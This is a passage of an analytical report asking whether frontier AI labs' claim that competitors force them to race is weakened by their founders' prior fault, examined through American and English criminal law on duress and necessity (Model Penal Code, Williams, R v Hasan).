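# Self-created predicaments and prior fault as limits on AI race excuses

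## What is the race excuse, and why would its origin matter?

Criminal law in many countries is lenient toward people who commit an offence under threat or to prevent something worse. But if a man joins a violent gang and its members later force him to help with a robbery, a court may deny him that leniency because he put himself in their power. Lawyers call this kind of blameworthy earlier conduct prior fault.

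Leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar plea. They warn that the technology could do catastrophic harm, but say they cannot hold back alone because competitors would carry on. The race excuse is the claim that a developer is justified, excused or less to blame for dangerous AI work because rivals would otherwise do it or overtake it. The founders of several leading companies started them to counter rivals they worried about. If that helped cause the race, the law on prior fault gives some reason to doubt how much the race can excuse.

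### How developers put it

The companies in question are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In September 2026 senior figures at two of them publicly asked for the race to slow down. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* about the "sobering fact" that people now alive will see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. In the essay's main request, which Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, Pachocki says that no lab has solved the problems of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. Pachocki also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *An Alien Mind*.

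The race excuse appears in Pachocki's case for further scaling. On Mowshowitz's reading, his main remaining argument is the need to defend against other people's scaled-up AI. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk scare us"), a hostile commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reads him the same way and calls this a standard arms-race argument. It also reports his caveat that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but argues that the caveat changes little, since a company that says both "we must be fastest" and "everyone should slow down" can act on only the first. But a lab can hold back part of its work while it asks for rules that bind everybody, and Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve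 safety*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own appeal on 12 September, a date inferred from Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said the company had faced a dilemma from the beginning. Not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast "is reckless". He wanted labs to coordinate to gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The US government was less receptive to slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four days before Amodei's essay: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

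Labs can disown an essay more easily than a safety policy, so their policies are a better guide to how the race excuse works in practice. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI states that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In a later document on legal compliance, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

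Anthropic went further in rewriting its policy around the behavior of others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment from 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever others do and one of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including slow government action and uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds. It also argued that one company may be unable to achieve some protections alone, and cited a RAND report which found the highest standard of security for model files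 "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out what the company will do in some competitive situations once it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. Anthropic deliberately makes no firm promise to wait in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation the race excuse describes,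 although it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover.

### Survival and prevention

These statements mix two versions of the race excuse. In the survival version, a lab argues that it will lose its place if it slows down. In the prevention version, it argues that if it slows down, someone worse will build the technology. Amodei described the pressure behind the survival version in a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a headline, *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is a clear example of the prevention version.

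Anthropic's policy combines survival and prevention in a single sentence. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the company argues, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this argument, a careful lab must stay at the frontier because its survival there helps with prevention. Amodei (2026) gave the fullest statement of this view in November, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on the choices of those who build it, and that a company that builds carefully can lead others to do the same. They copy its published safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety. On this account, the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist.

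The two versions differ in what would remain if the lab had never entered the field. The lab would face no pressure to keep its place, because it would have none to lose, but the danger that someone worse builds powerful AI might be unchanged. The survival version therefore always depends on the lab's own decision to enter, while the prevention version may not. If a lab values its survival only as a means of prevention, its excuse is exactly as good as the prevention argument.

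That "may not" matters because a lab can also add to the danger it wants to prevent. Amodei concedes this when he says that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's policy does not account for this possibility in one important case, when the company defends a risky decision partly on the ground that other AI systems pose risks anyway. The company must then publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead and describe its efforts to win regulation. Its board and an independent trust must both approve. These requirements are substantial, but none of them makes Anthropic estimate how far its own work has sped up its competitors, and the policy describes the risks from other systems as ones they pose "unavoidably".

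### The legal vocabulary

The two versions of the race excuse resemble two defenses in criminal law, and the defenses rest on different moral claims. A justification is a defense which says that the act was permissible in the circumstances. An excuse is a defense which says that the act was wrong but the person is not to blame for it. (The "excuse" in "race excuse" is the loose everyday word and covers both.)

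A driver who takes a mountain road in winter, gets stuck in a snowstorm and breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death can claim necessity. This defense, also called choice of evils, covers someone who does a lesser harm to avoid a greater one, and a broken door is a much smaller harm than a death. Necessity normally justifies the act. Most people would say that the driver did the right thing and should pay for the door.

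In a second version of the story, the cabin has an occupant, and a gunman threatens to shoot the driver unless he beats the occupant up. The driver obeys. It is harder to call that the right thing to do, but few people would be confident of doing better. Duress is a defense for someone who commits an offense because of a threat that a person of ordinary firmness could not resist. Katz's *Excuse: Duress* explains that lawyers usually class it as an excuse because it might be open to a person who helped to kill several others to save his own life, and who plainly did not choose the lesser evil. We are moved by the pressure on him and by a sense that the law cannot demand heroism. Some legal systems also have an excusing form of necessity, for natural dangers that put the same kind of pressure on a person.

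The survival version of the race excuse resembles duress, since the lab points to pressure on itself and need not show that giving in left the world better off. The prevention version resembles necessity, since the lab argues that going ahead is the lesser evil. This is the more ambitious plea because, if it succeeds, the lab did nothing wrong.

So far the driver has been unlucky. Suppose instead that a barrier blocked the road, with a sign saying it was closed because of storms. A driver who read the sign, understood the danger and drove round the barrier to shorten the trip was reckless, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who missed the sign while looking at a phone was negligent, because negligence means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it. Both drivers have prior fault, which is blameworthy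 earlier conduct that brought about, or exposed the person to, the situation later pleaded as a defense. If the wind had carried the sign away and nothing else gave warning, the driver would be in the same situation with little or no prior fault.

Even the driver who recklessly took the closed road ought to break into the cabin, since nobody thinks a person should freeze to death to make amends for ignoring a sign. But the recklessness plainly matters, and lawyers have disagreed about whether it makes the driver responsible for the break-in, for the decision to take the road, or only for the cost of the door.

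In another variation, which fits the prevention version, the driver breaks in to save a hiker lying in the snow outside. If the hiker was already on the mountain, the driver's folly in taking the road did not contribute to the hiker's danger, and it would be odd to hold it against the rescue. But if the hiker came up because the driver's tracks made the road look passable, the driver helped cause the emergency. Much of the dispute about AI labs is over whether they helped create the danger they aim to prevent.

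### The argument to test

Put in order, the case against the race excuse runs as follows.

1. A lab does AI work that it regards as dangerous, and pleads the race.
2. The lab helped to create the race, or chose to enter it.
3. It did so culpably, which means recklessly or at least negligently.
4. People who are to blame for their own predicament cannot rely on it in full to escape blame for what they then do.
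5. So the lab's plea fails, or weakens.

The statements of 2026 supply step 1 for the companies themselves. Employees who arrived later, investors and governments also plead the race, but they may not share the founders' fault. Step 2 depends partly on why people founded the leading labs and whether those labs sped up the race. It also raises a causal puzzle, because one lab's entry may make no difference if the race would have happened anyway. Step 3 depends on what the founders could have foreseen and on how much foresight blame requires. American law differs on the second question from English law since *R v Hasan*.

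The law is most useful for step 4. American, English and German rules all give prior fault some effect, but they differ on how much. They reflect a dispute over whether the fault should deprive people of their defense or count as a separate wrong. The size of the effect in step 5 may also depend on whether the lab can regain its excuse by withdrawing, and on what it owes others if it stays in a dilemma of its own making.

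The labs' best answer challenges step 3. Taking a risk is reckless or negligent only if the risk is unjustifiable. Someone who drives round the barrier to save a hiker already dying on the mountain knowingly takes a risk but does no wrong. Amodei's account of Anthropic's founding has the same structure. If a careful company made the whole field safer, and its founders had good grounds to expect that, then entering the race was justified and there was no prior fault to undermine the later excuse. This answer is serious, but it depends on evidence about what the founders knew and what effect their entry had.

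### What an analogy from criminal law can establish

This report treats the legal rules on prior fault as worked-out moral judgments. No lab is being prosecuted, and no court is known to have applied the rules to the race to build AI. Judges and legislators have had to decide, over many cases and with someone's liberty at stake, how far a person may rely on a predicament of their own making, and their answers are more exact than most people's intuitions. But the rules also reflect concerns other than blame. Katz describes English judges who feared that a duress defense to murder would be a charter for terrorists, and American courts that hesitated to excuse prisoners who fled from threatened rape because a generous rule might encourage escapes. A lab's critics cannot simply apply a rule to the lab if the rule exists for reasons like these.

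Applied literally, the law of duress would reject the survival version of the excuse before the question of origin came up. Duress requires a threat of something unlawful. In Katz's example, a man who robs a bank because he would otherwise lose his house to the mortgage lender has no defense, and a company that may lose customers to a faster competitor is in much the same position. Many codes also require the threat to be imminent, partly because, as Katz reports, a person facing a more distant threat may have other ways to avert it. The labs' appeals for coordination suggest that they believe such ways exist. Anthropic's policy says the feared situation, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen".

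These are good objections to the race excuse, but they don't depend on who created the race. To see why its origin matters, we can assume for the sake of argument that competitive pressure can be severe enough to excuse a lab's conduct, and that the danger from a worse developer can be real enough to justify it. A lab that had no part in creating the race would then have a sound defense. The question is how much of that defense remains for a lab that helped create it.

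## When does American law deny a defense to someone who created the danger?

Most American criminal law is state law, but many states have borrowed from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the code in 1962 for legislatures to copy or adapt. The code has no legal force of its own, but the institute's director counted 34 state enactments that it had influenced. Under the code, prior fault affects the two defenses that the race excuse resembles in different ways. A person who recklessly gets into a situation where duress is probable loses the duress defense completely, but one who recklessly creates an emergency loses the choice-of-evils defense only against some charges.

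### Duress under the Model Penal Code

Section 2.09 of the Code allows duress as a defense when someone used or threatened unlawful force. Subsection (2) denies the defense to anyone who "recklessly placed himself in a situation in which it was probable" that he would face duress.

Under the Code, a person is reckless only if he disregards a risk he knows about and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. A man who joins a gang honestly believing it is a motorcycle club is not reckless, however foolish he may be. The person's purpose also counts in judging whether the deviation is gross, so an undercover officer who joins the gang to protect its victims is not reckless either.

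The person must also have placed himself in the situation, which a kidnap victim has not done. But he need not have created the danger. Someone who joins a gang meets this requirement even though the gang existed before he joined and might have continued without him.

Finally, duress must have been probable. Recklessness alone doesn't require this, because a person can be reckless about a fairly small chance of a terrible result. But the defendant need not have foreseen the crime he would be coerced into committing. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, the law professor Paul Robinson (1985) objected that someone who is reckless about facing coercion is not necessarily reckless about injuring another person as a result. Under the Code, a court can still convict the defendant of injuring that person intentionally.

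Subsection (2) has a milder rule for negligence. Suppose a woman accepts a ride from men she should have recognized as robbers. They force her at gunpoint to drive the getaway car, and she runs over a pedestrian. She can still plead duress to robbery, which requires more than negligence, but not to negligent homicide, because negligence is enough for that offense and she was negligent in getting into the car.

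### Choice of evils under the Model Penal Code

Under section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a person who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency, or in judging what it required, loses the choice-of-evils defense to any offense for which that degree of fault is enough. A person who recklessly caused the emergency can still raise the defense against a charge that requires purpose or knowledge. This protection is limited because, under the Code, recklessness is enough for any offense whose definition does not specify a mental state.

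Robinson reports that in 1958 the drafters explained the matching rule as a way to avoid convicting people of purposeful crimes when their only real fault was recklessness or negligence. Two years later, in their comments on duress, they accepted that result. They thought it permissible because duress was an exceptional defense and because they expected the duress rule to apply mainly to people who involve themselves in crime, "in which case too fine a line need not be drawn."

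The different treatment also makes some moral sense. Hawaii's official commentary on its duress statute, the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-231*, bases the defense on the idea that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. That reason is weaker when someone is in those circumstances only because he did what most people would have refused to do. But an act that is the lesser evil remains so no matter who caused the emergency, so the law still has some reason to permit it.

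Section 3.02(2) mentions people who cause an emergency recklessly or negligently but omits those who do so on purpose. Read literally, it would treat the deliberate wrongdoer better than the careless one. In *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, DeGirolami (2009) argues that courts should fill this gap by denying the defense to people who create an emergency on purpose, even for purposeful crimes. His survey of American law found no jurisdiction that expressly allows them the defense.

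### How the states vary

States have changed the duress rule in small ways that affect who loses the defense. The New York Penal Law's section on *Duress* denies the defense to people who intentionally or recklessly expose themselves to probable duress, but it has no rule for negligence, so a careless defendant keeps the defense. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' section on *Duress* (2023) and the Maine Revised Statutes' section on *Duress* keep the Code's separate rule for negligence but require criminal negligence. In homicide cases, duress can only reduce murder to manslaughter in New Jersey, and it is unavailable in Maine to anyone who killed intentionally or knowingly.

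The Massachusetts jury instructions on *Duress* (2017) deny the defense to a defendant who voluntarily joined a criminal enterprise in which coercion was likely. They also deny it to anyone who recklessly entered a situation where coercion was likely, without mentioning crime. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' section on *Duress* (2017), for the defense to fail, the coercion need only have been "foreseeable", which is easier to prove than that it was likely.

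States differ much more on choice of evils. According to DeGirolami, the most common approach is New York's, which denies the defense, whatever the charge, if the defendant was at all at fault for the emergency. Arizona denies it to people who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly put themselves in a situation where they would probably have to commit the offense. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes copies the Code's matching rule, as do the statutes of Maine, Nebraska and several other states.

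Colorado is among the strictest states. Its statute on *Choice of evils* requires that the danger arise "through no conduct of the actor", so even a blameless contribution defeats the defense. DeGirolami reports that the official commentary to the Model Penal Code gives the example of a man who breaks the speed limit to get his pregnant wife to the hospital. He contributed to the emergency, but nobody would blame him for that. Robinson argues more generally that a person who blamelessly contributes to an emergency is no more to blame than a person who did not contribute at all. This objection is convincing, so a critic who rejects the labs' race excuse should point to something the founders did wrong rather than rely on Colorado's rule.

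### Williams v. State

The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland applied the duress rule in *Williams v. State* (1994). In March 1990, Marvin Williams knocked at the apartment of a clergyman, Chris Hale. When Hale partly opened the door, Williams and three other men rushed in. One of the men held a gun to Hale's face while they demanded money and drugs. They found no drugs and left with nothing.

Williams testified that the other three had abducted him and threatened to kill him unless he showed them where a drug dealer kept his stash. He did not know, so he took them to Hale's apartment and said the stash was there. The men had some reason to think he knew. They had once belonged to the dealer's organization, and Williams had borrowed money from the dealer's brother and made two drug runs to New York to help repay it, although he cooperated with the police during the second.

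The trial judge accepted that Williams had been under some duress, but thought the pressure was to repay a debt. He convicted Williams of attempted armed robbery, housebreaking and a handgun offense, and imposed concurrent sentences of up to eight years. Maryland had no duress statute, so the appeal judges reviewed decisions from other states and the federal courts. Several federal courts went further than the Code and denied the defense to people who had been merely negligent. The Maryland judges adopted the Code's rule on recklessness and upheld the convictions. They reasoned that Williams had chosen to get involved with the drug ring and would not have been in his predicament otherwise.

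The judges adopted a demanding test but applied an easier one. The abduction would not have happened without Williams's drug dealings, but that does not show it was probable when he began them. The judges did not explain how likely such an abduction was, or how aware Williams was of the danger. The result may still be right, since people who owe money to drug dealers can expect threats. But the reasoning would deny the defense to almost anyone whose earlier choices led to trouble, including the founder of any company that later came under pressure from competitors.

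Maryland's rule has since become looser in its wording too. The judges in *Williams* had required that coercion be probable. In *Darwin Naum Monroy Madrid v. State of Maryland* (2021), a teenage MS-13 member had killed one man and shot at another, and said he feared the gang would punish him if he disobeyed an order to kill. Maryland's highest court held that he faced no imminent threat, and added that he had intentionally or recklessly put himself where coercion was "reasonably foreseeable".

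### The camper and the firebreak

Robinson's example illustrates how these rules differ. A defective muffler on a camper's vehicle starts a forest fire. The camper burns a strip of land as a firebreak to limit the damage, and a prosecutor charges him with arson. Suppose that the fire was heading for a town and that burning the strip was clearly the lesser evil. The camper was blameless if the muffler failed without warning, negligent if he should have noticed the defect and the danger, and reckless if he knew that the muffler was throwing sparks into dry grass and drove on.

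Duress does not cover the forest fire because no person is threatening him. To test the duress rules, suppose instead that men force him at gunpoint to burn the strip, and that he was at fault for driving into their territory. The following results apply each rule as written and assume that the coercion was probable enough to satisfy it.

| Rule | No fault | Negligent | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
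| Choice of evils, Model Penal Code | Keeps defense | Loses it only for crimes of negligence | Loses it for crimes of recklessness or negligence; keeps it for intentional arson |
| Choice of evils, New York | Keeps defense | Loses it | Loses it |
| Choice of evils, Arizona | Keeps defense | Keeps it | Loses it, if he would probably have to burn land |
| Choice of evils, Colorado | Loses defense | Loses it | Loses it |
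| Duress, Model Penal Code | Keeps defense | Loses it only for crimes of negligence | Loses it |
| Duress, New Jersey and Maine | Keeps defense | Loses it only for crimes of criminal negligence | Loses it |
| Duress, New York, Massachusetts and Colorado | Keeps defense | Keeps it | Loses it |
| Duress, several federal courts | Keeps defense | Loses it | Loses it |

Even if a reckless camper keeps his defense to arson under the Code, a prosecutor can still charge the original reckless act as a crime of recklessness, such as criminal mischief, according to a textbook passage reproduced on vLex, a legal database. Robinson would go further and place all the blame on the earlier act.

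Robinson points out a difficulty that the table does not show. The camper could be reckless about having a broken muffler, about its throwing sparks, about a spark starting a forest fire, or about the fire threatening a town so that he had to burn someone's land. He may have known that the muffler was broken but thought only about the noise. Section 3.02(2) refers to fault in "bringing about the situation" that requires the choice. The most natural reading is that he must at least have been reckless about starting a dangerous fire, but the drafters did not settle the point.

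The same difficulty arises for AI companies. A founder might have been reckless about adding another competitor, speeding up the whole field, or creating a race so close that no developer felt able to stop for safety. Proving that the founder was reckless about adding a competitor would not prove recklessness about creating such a race.

### Applying the rules to a lab

To compare a lab with the camper, we need to know what offense its conduct most resembles. The best candidate is reckless endangerment, the crime of recklessly exposing other people to a risk of death or serious injury. A prosecutor need not show that anybody was hurt, so the offense fits a complaint about catastrophic risk. Because recklessness is enough for conviction, the Code's more generous rule on choice of evils would not help a reckless founder, who would lose that defense as well as duress.

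A negligent founder would do much better. Negligence is not enough for reckless endangerment, so under the Code he would keep both duress and choice of evils. In New York he would keep only duress. If we take the Code as the best guide to blame, the case against a lab depends on showing that its founders knew of the risk and took it without good reason, not just that they should have thought harder.

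The two defenses also differ in what earlier conduct can forfeit them. A founder can lose duress by placing himself in the situation, but he can lose choice of evils only if he helped bring it about. This difference closely matches the one between the two versions of the race excuse. A founder who joined a race already under way placed himself under competitive pressure, which counts against the survival version even if he did not make the race worse. The prevention version is safe unless he also contributed to the danger. The drafters intended courts to consider the two defenses independently, so a lab could lose one and keep the other. But in Colorado, a defendant who pleads duress cannot also plead choice of evils unless separate facts support it, according to the model jury instructions in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Affirmative Defenses*. Labs often base both versions of the excuse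 on the same facts, so this rule could prevent them from pleading both defenses.

The survival version of the excuse would fail as a duress defense anyway. Understanding Criminal Law's *§ 23.08 Model Penal Code* (2022), a student textbook chapter, explains that duress under the Code does not cover threats to property or reputation. The choice-of-evils defense is broader, and the textbook passage on vLex suggests that it could cover economic harm. But the harm to the lab from losing its position would have to outweigh the danger to everyone else, and no company's market share is worth a risk of catastrophe.

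If competition can nevertheless put a lab under something like duress, "placed himself" fits the founders reasonably well, since they chose to start the company and could have worked on something else. It fits the company less easily, because a company cannot choose to enter a field before it exists. We have to treat the founders' choice as the company's own, which seems fair while they still run it. The company also keeps making choices that increase the pressure on it, such as raising money from investors who expect it to keep up with its rivals.

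The Code's "probable" requirement is harder to satisfy. At the time of founding, it must have been probable that competitive pressure would become too strong for a person of reasonable firmness to resist and would push the lab toward dangerous work. The competition that every founder can expect is not enough. Whether the requirement is met depends on what each set of founders could see when they started. Under the looser standard in Colorado or in *Madrid*, it would be enough that such pressure was foreseeable, even if unlikely. A critic who uses the looser standard should admit that it makes the founders' fault less serious, because people foresee many bad outcomes that they reasonably expect to avoid.

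Founding an AI company is also lawful, and the drafters wrote the harsh duress rule mainly with criminals in mind. Founders could still lose the defense, because neither the Code nor the second bar in Massachusetts requires the earlier conduct to be a crime. But the drafters' reason for not drawing fine distinctions does not apply to people who start a lawful business, so a fair analogy should look closely at what the founders knew and why they acted.

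In a 1920 Michigan case that the Maryland judges discuss in *Williams*, three bank robbers made a taxi driver take them to and from the bank. He said that they were strangers and that he had known nothing of their plan, and the state supreme court reversed his conviction. Taxi drivers know that a passenger might turn out to be dangerous, but they do not lose the defense of duress just by going to work. A founder who had only a general idea that rivals might cut corners is in much the same position, but one who expected a race in which every lab would feel forced to neglect safety is more like a driver who agrees to take passengers after seeing their guns.

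Even that founder can still argue that entering the race was justified because it made the race safer, which is the labs' best answer. The Code leaves room for this argument because its definition of recklessness depends partly on the purpose of the conduct.

A lab could make a similar argument about its present work. To prove reckless endangerment, a prosecutor must show that the risk the lab is taking now is unjustifiable. A lab that had lost its choice-of-evils defense could still reply that stopping would put everyone in greater danger, so the prosecutor has not proved an element of the offense. Section 3.02(2) does not clearly rule this out. Judges might well resist the argument, since a reckless camper could use it to recover the defense that the subsection took away. But if they refused to consider the present danger at all, they would have to treat a firebreak that saves a town like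 any other fire.

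## How much foresight does English law require after R v Hasan?

Under the Model Penal Code, a person charged with burglary or robbery loses the duress defense only by knowingly running the risk of coercion. English law is stricter. Under R v Hasan (2005), people also lose the defense if they should have seen the risk but did not, even if they could not have guessed what they would be forced to do.

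### The driver and the safe

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *R v Hasan (Aytach)* in 2005. According to its judgment, Hasan worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. In August 1999 he took a prostitute to a client who had changed his mind. Prosecutors said he forced his way in with a knife and took about £4,000 from a safe. Hasan said he had only collected a £50 cancellation fee, and had later mentioned the safe to Taeger in front of her new boyfriend, Frank Sullivan. The jury acquitted him of that burglary.

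Sullivan had a reputation as a violent man and a drug dealer. He wanted Taeger to get rid of Hasan, who stopped working for her that autumn after a row. Hasan testified that Sullivan visited him around Christmas, talked about killing three people and offered to show him a body in the boot of a car. In January 2000, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home. Sullivan told him to get the money from the client's safe, or he and his family would come to harm. The other man drove him to the house, gave him a knife and said he had a gun himself. Hasan broke in but could neither open the safe nor carry it away.

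Hasan admitted this second burglary and pleaded duress. The judge put four questions to the jury. Did threats that he genuinely believed drive him to do it? Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same? Could he have avoided it without harm to his family? Had he chosen to put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to be threatened? The defense would fail if the jury were sure that the answer to any one of these went against him. They convicted him, and he received nine years in prison.

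Nobody knows which question decided the case. The jury may have disbelieved him, although the police had found a body in the car, which confirmed part of his story.

### What the earlier cases required

Judges developed the English rule on prior fault in cases about gangs and paramilitaries. In *Regina v Fitzpatrick*, a Northern Irish case of 1977, Lord Lowry refused the defense of duress to a man who had exposed himself to compulsion by joining a group with "criminal objectives and coercive methods". In *R v Sharp* (1987), the English Court of Appeal applied the rule to anyone who knowingly joined a criminal gang, knew that it might press him to commit an offense, and was an active member when it did. A year later, in *R v Shepherd*, the same court quashed a conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider duress.

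These cases left it unclear what kind of pressure the person had to expect. *Z, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal's judgment on Hasan's first appeal, which refers to him as Z to conceal his name, discusses in detail three cases about drug debts that exposed the problem. In *R v Baker and Ward* (1999), two cannabis dealers had failed to pay for a £10,000 supply. They said their creditors used violence to make them rob a superstore. The jury asked the judge whether someone who joins a group trading in drugs can say that he did not join one that might involve him in armed robbery. The Court of Appeal held that the men would lose the defense only if they had known that the group might force them to commit offenses of the type charged.

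Soon afterwards, the same court took a different view in *R v Heath*. A heroin user who owed his supplier £1,500 had agreed under threat to work as a courier. The court held that he could not rely on duress because he had known that drug suppliers might use violence against people in debt to them. In *R v Harmer* (2001), on almost identical facts, the judges applied this reasoning to a man who had expected violence if he did not pay but had not foreseen that anybody would make him commit a crime.

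The criminal lawyer Sir John Smith objected to this. A terrorist group exists to commit violent crimes, so a recruit can expect an order to commit one. A drug user in debt can expect a beating for not paying, but Smith thought being forced to pay a debt was very different from being forced to commit a crime.

In Hasan's first appeal, the Court of Appeal agreed with Smith and returned to *Baker and Ward*. It gave the example of a pickpocket who joins a gang knowing that the others may use threats to keep him picking pockets. The court saw no reason in principle why he should lose the defense if they unexpectedly forced him to carry out an armed robbery, though it accepted that policy might require a harsher rule. By the same reasoning, Hasan might have expected trouble from working in a prostitution business without expecting anyone to force him into an aggravated burglary. The trial judge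 had not asked the jury to consider this. The court also found errors in the third question and in the use of Hasan's confidential conversation with the police, and it quashed the conviction. It left open whether a person should lose the defense because of a risk he should have foreseen but did not.

### What the House of Lords changed

The prosecution appealed, and in March 2005 the House of Lords restored the conviction. According to LCCSA's *R v HASAN (2005)* (2005), a summary by a London solicitors' association, the ruling denies the defense to a defendant who chose to associate with criminals and foresaw, or "ought reasonably to have foreseen", that they might use violent threats to put him under "any compulsion".

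The test of what a defendant "ought reasonably to have foreseen" replaces *Sharp*'s requirement of actual knowledge. A defendant who did not notice the risk can now lose the defense if a reasonable person would have noticed it. This was consistent with Lord Bingham's wider approach to duress. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland, in *The Queen v Patrick Joseph Hutchinson* (2006), quotes his observation that most of the tests for duress already depended on what was reasonable, and his statement that a defendant must believe in the threat reasonably as well as genuinely. But Hasan's conviction did not depend on the new standard, since the trial judge had asked the jury what Hasan actually knew.

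The phrase "any compulsion" settled the other dispute. The defendant need not have foreseen pressure to commit the crime charged, or any crime, so *Baker and Ward* was wrong. E-Law Resources' *R v Hasan*, a case summary for students, quotes Lord Bingham's reason. Such a defendant has "voluntarily surrendered his will to the domination of another", so it should not matter how the other person uses that power. Lord Bingham also thought, as a matter of policy, that the law should discourage people from associating with known criminals and be slow to excuse the crimes of those who do.

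The argument from domination works well against the pickpocket, who has joined people who get their way by force and has no say over what they will want next. It is less convincing for the drug user in *Harmer*, whose relationship with his supplier began as a purchase. It barely applies to Hasan, who had worked for Taeger before Sullivan arrived and who left after Sullivan turned against him. Hasan had argued in the Court of Appeal that the fourth question should never have gone to the jury. The court had rejected that argument because prostitution rackets are "rarely far away from violence" and Hasan, Taeger and Sullivan had for a time belonged to the same one.

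### Baroness Hale and abusive relationships

Baroness Hale agreed that the conviction should stand, but she wrote separately because she was worried about people who live with someone violent. She accepted that the law could deny duress to those who choose to join gangs or deal in drugs, but thought it quite different to deny it to someone who becomes close to a violent man for another reason and then finds it hard to get away. For the same reason, she wanted to require foresight of compulsion to commit crime. A woman with a violent husband may foresee that he will force her to cook and clean, but it would be perverse to hold that foresight against her if he later threatened her into shoplifting or lying in court.

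The other judges did not take this up. An article in Family Law calls it a missed opportunity and argues that a rule designed to confront gang culture has made duress harder to establish for everyone, including frightened women.

Hale's example shows that foresight and fault are different. The woman may foresee violence more clearly than any gang recruit, but she has done nothing wrong by marrying, or by staying with her children. In the gang cases, the decision to join deserves blame, and foresight only connects that decision to the later threats. Without a wrongful decision, foresight gives little reason to remove an excuse.

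### After Hasan

The English Court of Appeal broadened the rule further in *R v Ali* (2008). The New Law Journal's *CRIMINAL LAW* (2008) reports Lord Justice Dyson's view that the core question is whether the defendant voluntarily put himself in a position where he foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of compulsion by threats of violence. The occupation of the people making the threats does not matter, although in practice they will almost always be criminals. This makes Baroness Hale's worry more serious, because the rule now seems to cover a woman whose husband is violent at home but has no criminal business. She would have to argue that she did not voluntarily put herself in that situation.

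In Ireland, the leading modern case on duress concerns a prison officer, Trevor Gleeson. In 2009 the police stopped his car and recovered a bag of drugs that they had seen someone throw from it. He said that criminals inside and outside the prison had threatened him to make him smuggle drugs in, and that he had meant to dump them. The trial judge told the jury to ask what a sober person of reasonable firmness, of his age and gender, would have done. In *Director of Public Prosecutions -v- Gleeson* (2016), the Irish Court of Appeal thought this test too objective, because the jury should also have considered how the threats would affect someone working among dangerous prisoners. It set his conviction aside, but O'Loughlin reports in *Supreme Court rules prison officer's drug possession conviction should not have been overturned* that the Supreme Court disagreed in 2018.

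The Irish Supreme Court's judgment draws on Lord Bingham's list of the elements of duress in *Hasan*, so the case has some influence in Ireland. But the dispute over Gleeson's trial was about how firmly a person must resist threats, not whether he was to blame for being exposed to them. The judgment is therefore weak evidence that Ireland has adopted the *Hasan* rule on foresight. Legal Blog, an unsigned guide to Irish law, describes voluntary exposure by reference to what a reasonable person would know, but cites no Irish decision that settles the point.

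### The same driver under each rule

Suppose a young man takes a job driving for a drug dealer. The dealer carries a gun and jokes about what happened to the last driver. Anyone else would see the danger, but the young man takes it all for bragging and never imagines that the dealer might threaten him. Six months later the dealer threatens to kill him unless he robs a shop. A second driver borrows money from the dealer and expects a beating if he doesn't repay it, but it never occurs to him that the dealer might make him commit a crime. The dealer makes him rob the shop too.

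| Rule | First driver, who saw no danger | Second driver, who expected only violence over his debt |
|---|---|---|
| *Sharp* (1987) | Keeps defense | Keeps it |
| *Baker and Ward* (1999) | Keeps defense | Keeps it |
| *Heath* and *Harmer* | Keeps defense | Loses it |
| *Hasan* (2005) | Loses defense | Loses it |
| Model Penal Code | Keeps defense to robbery | Unclear |

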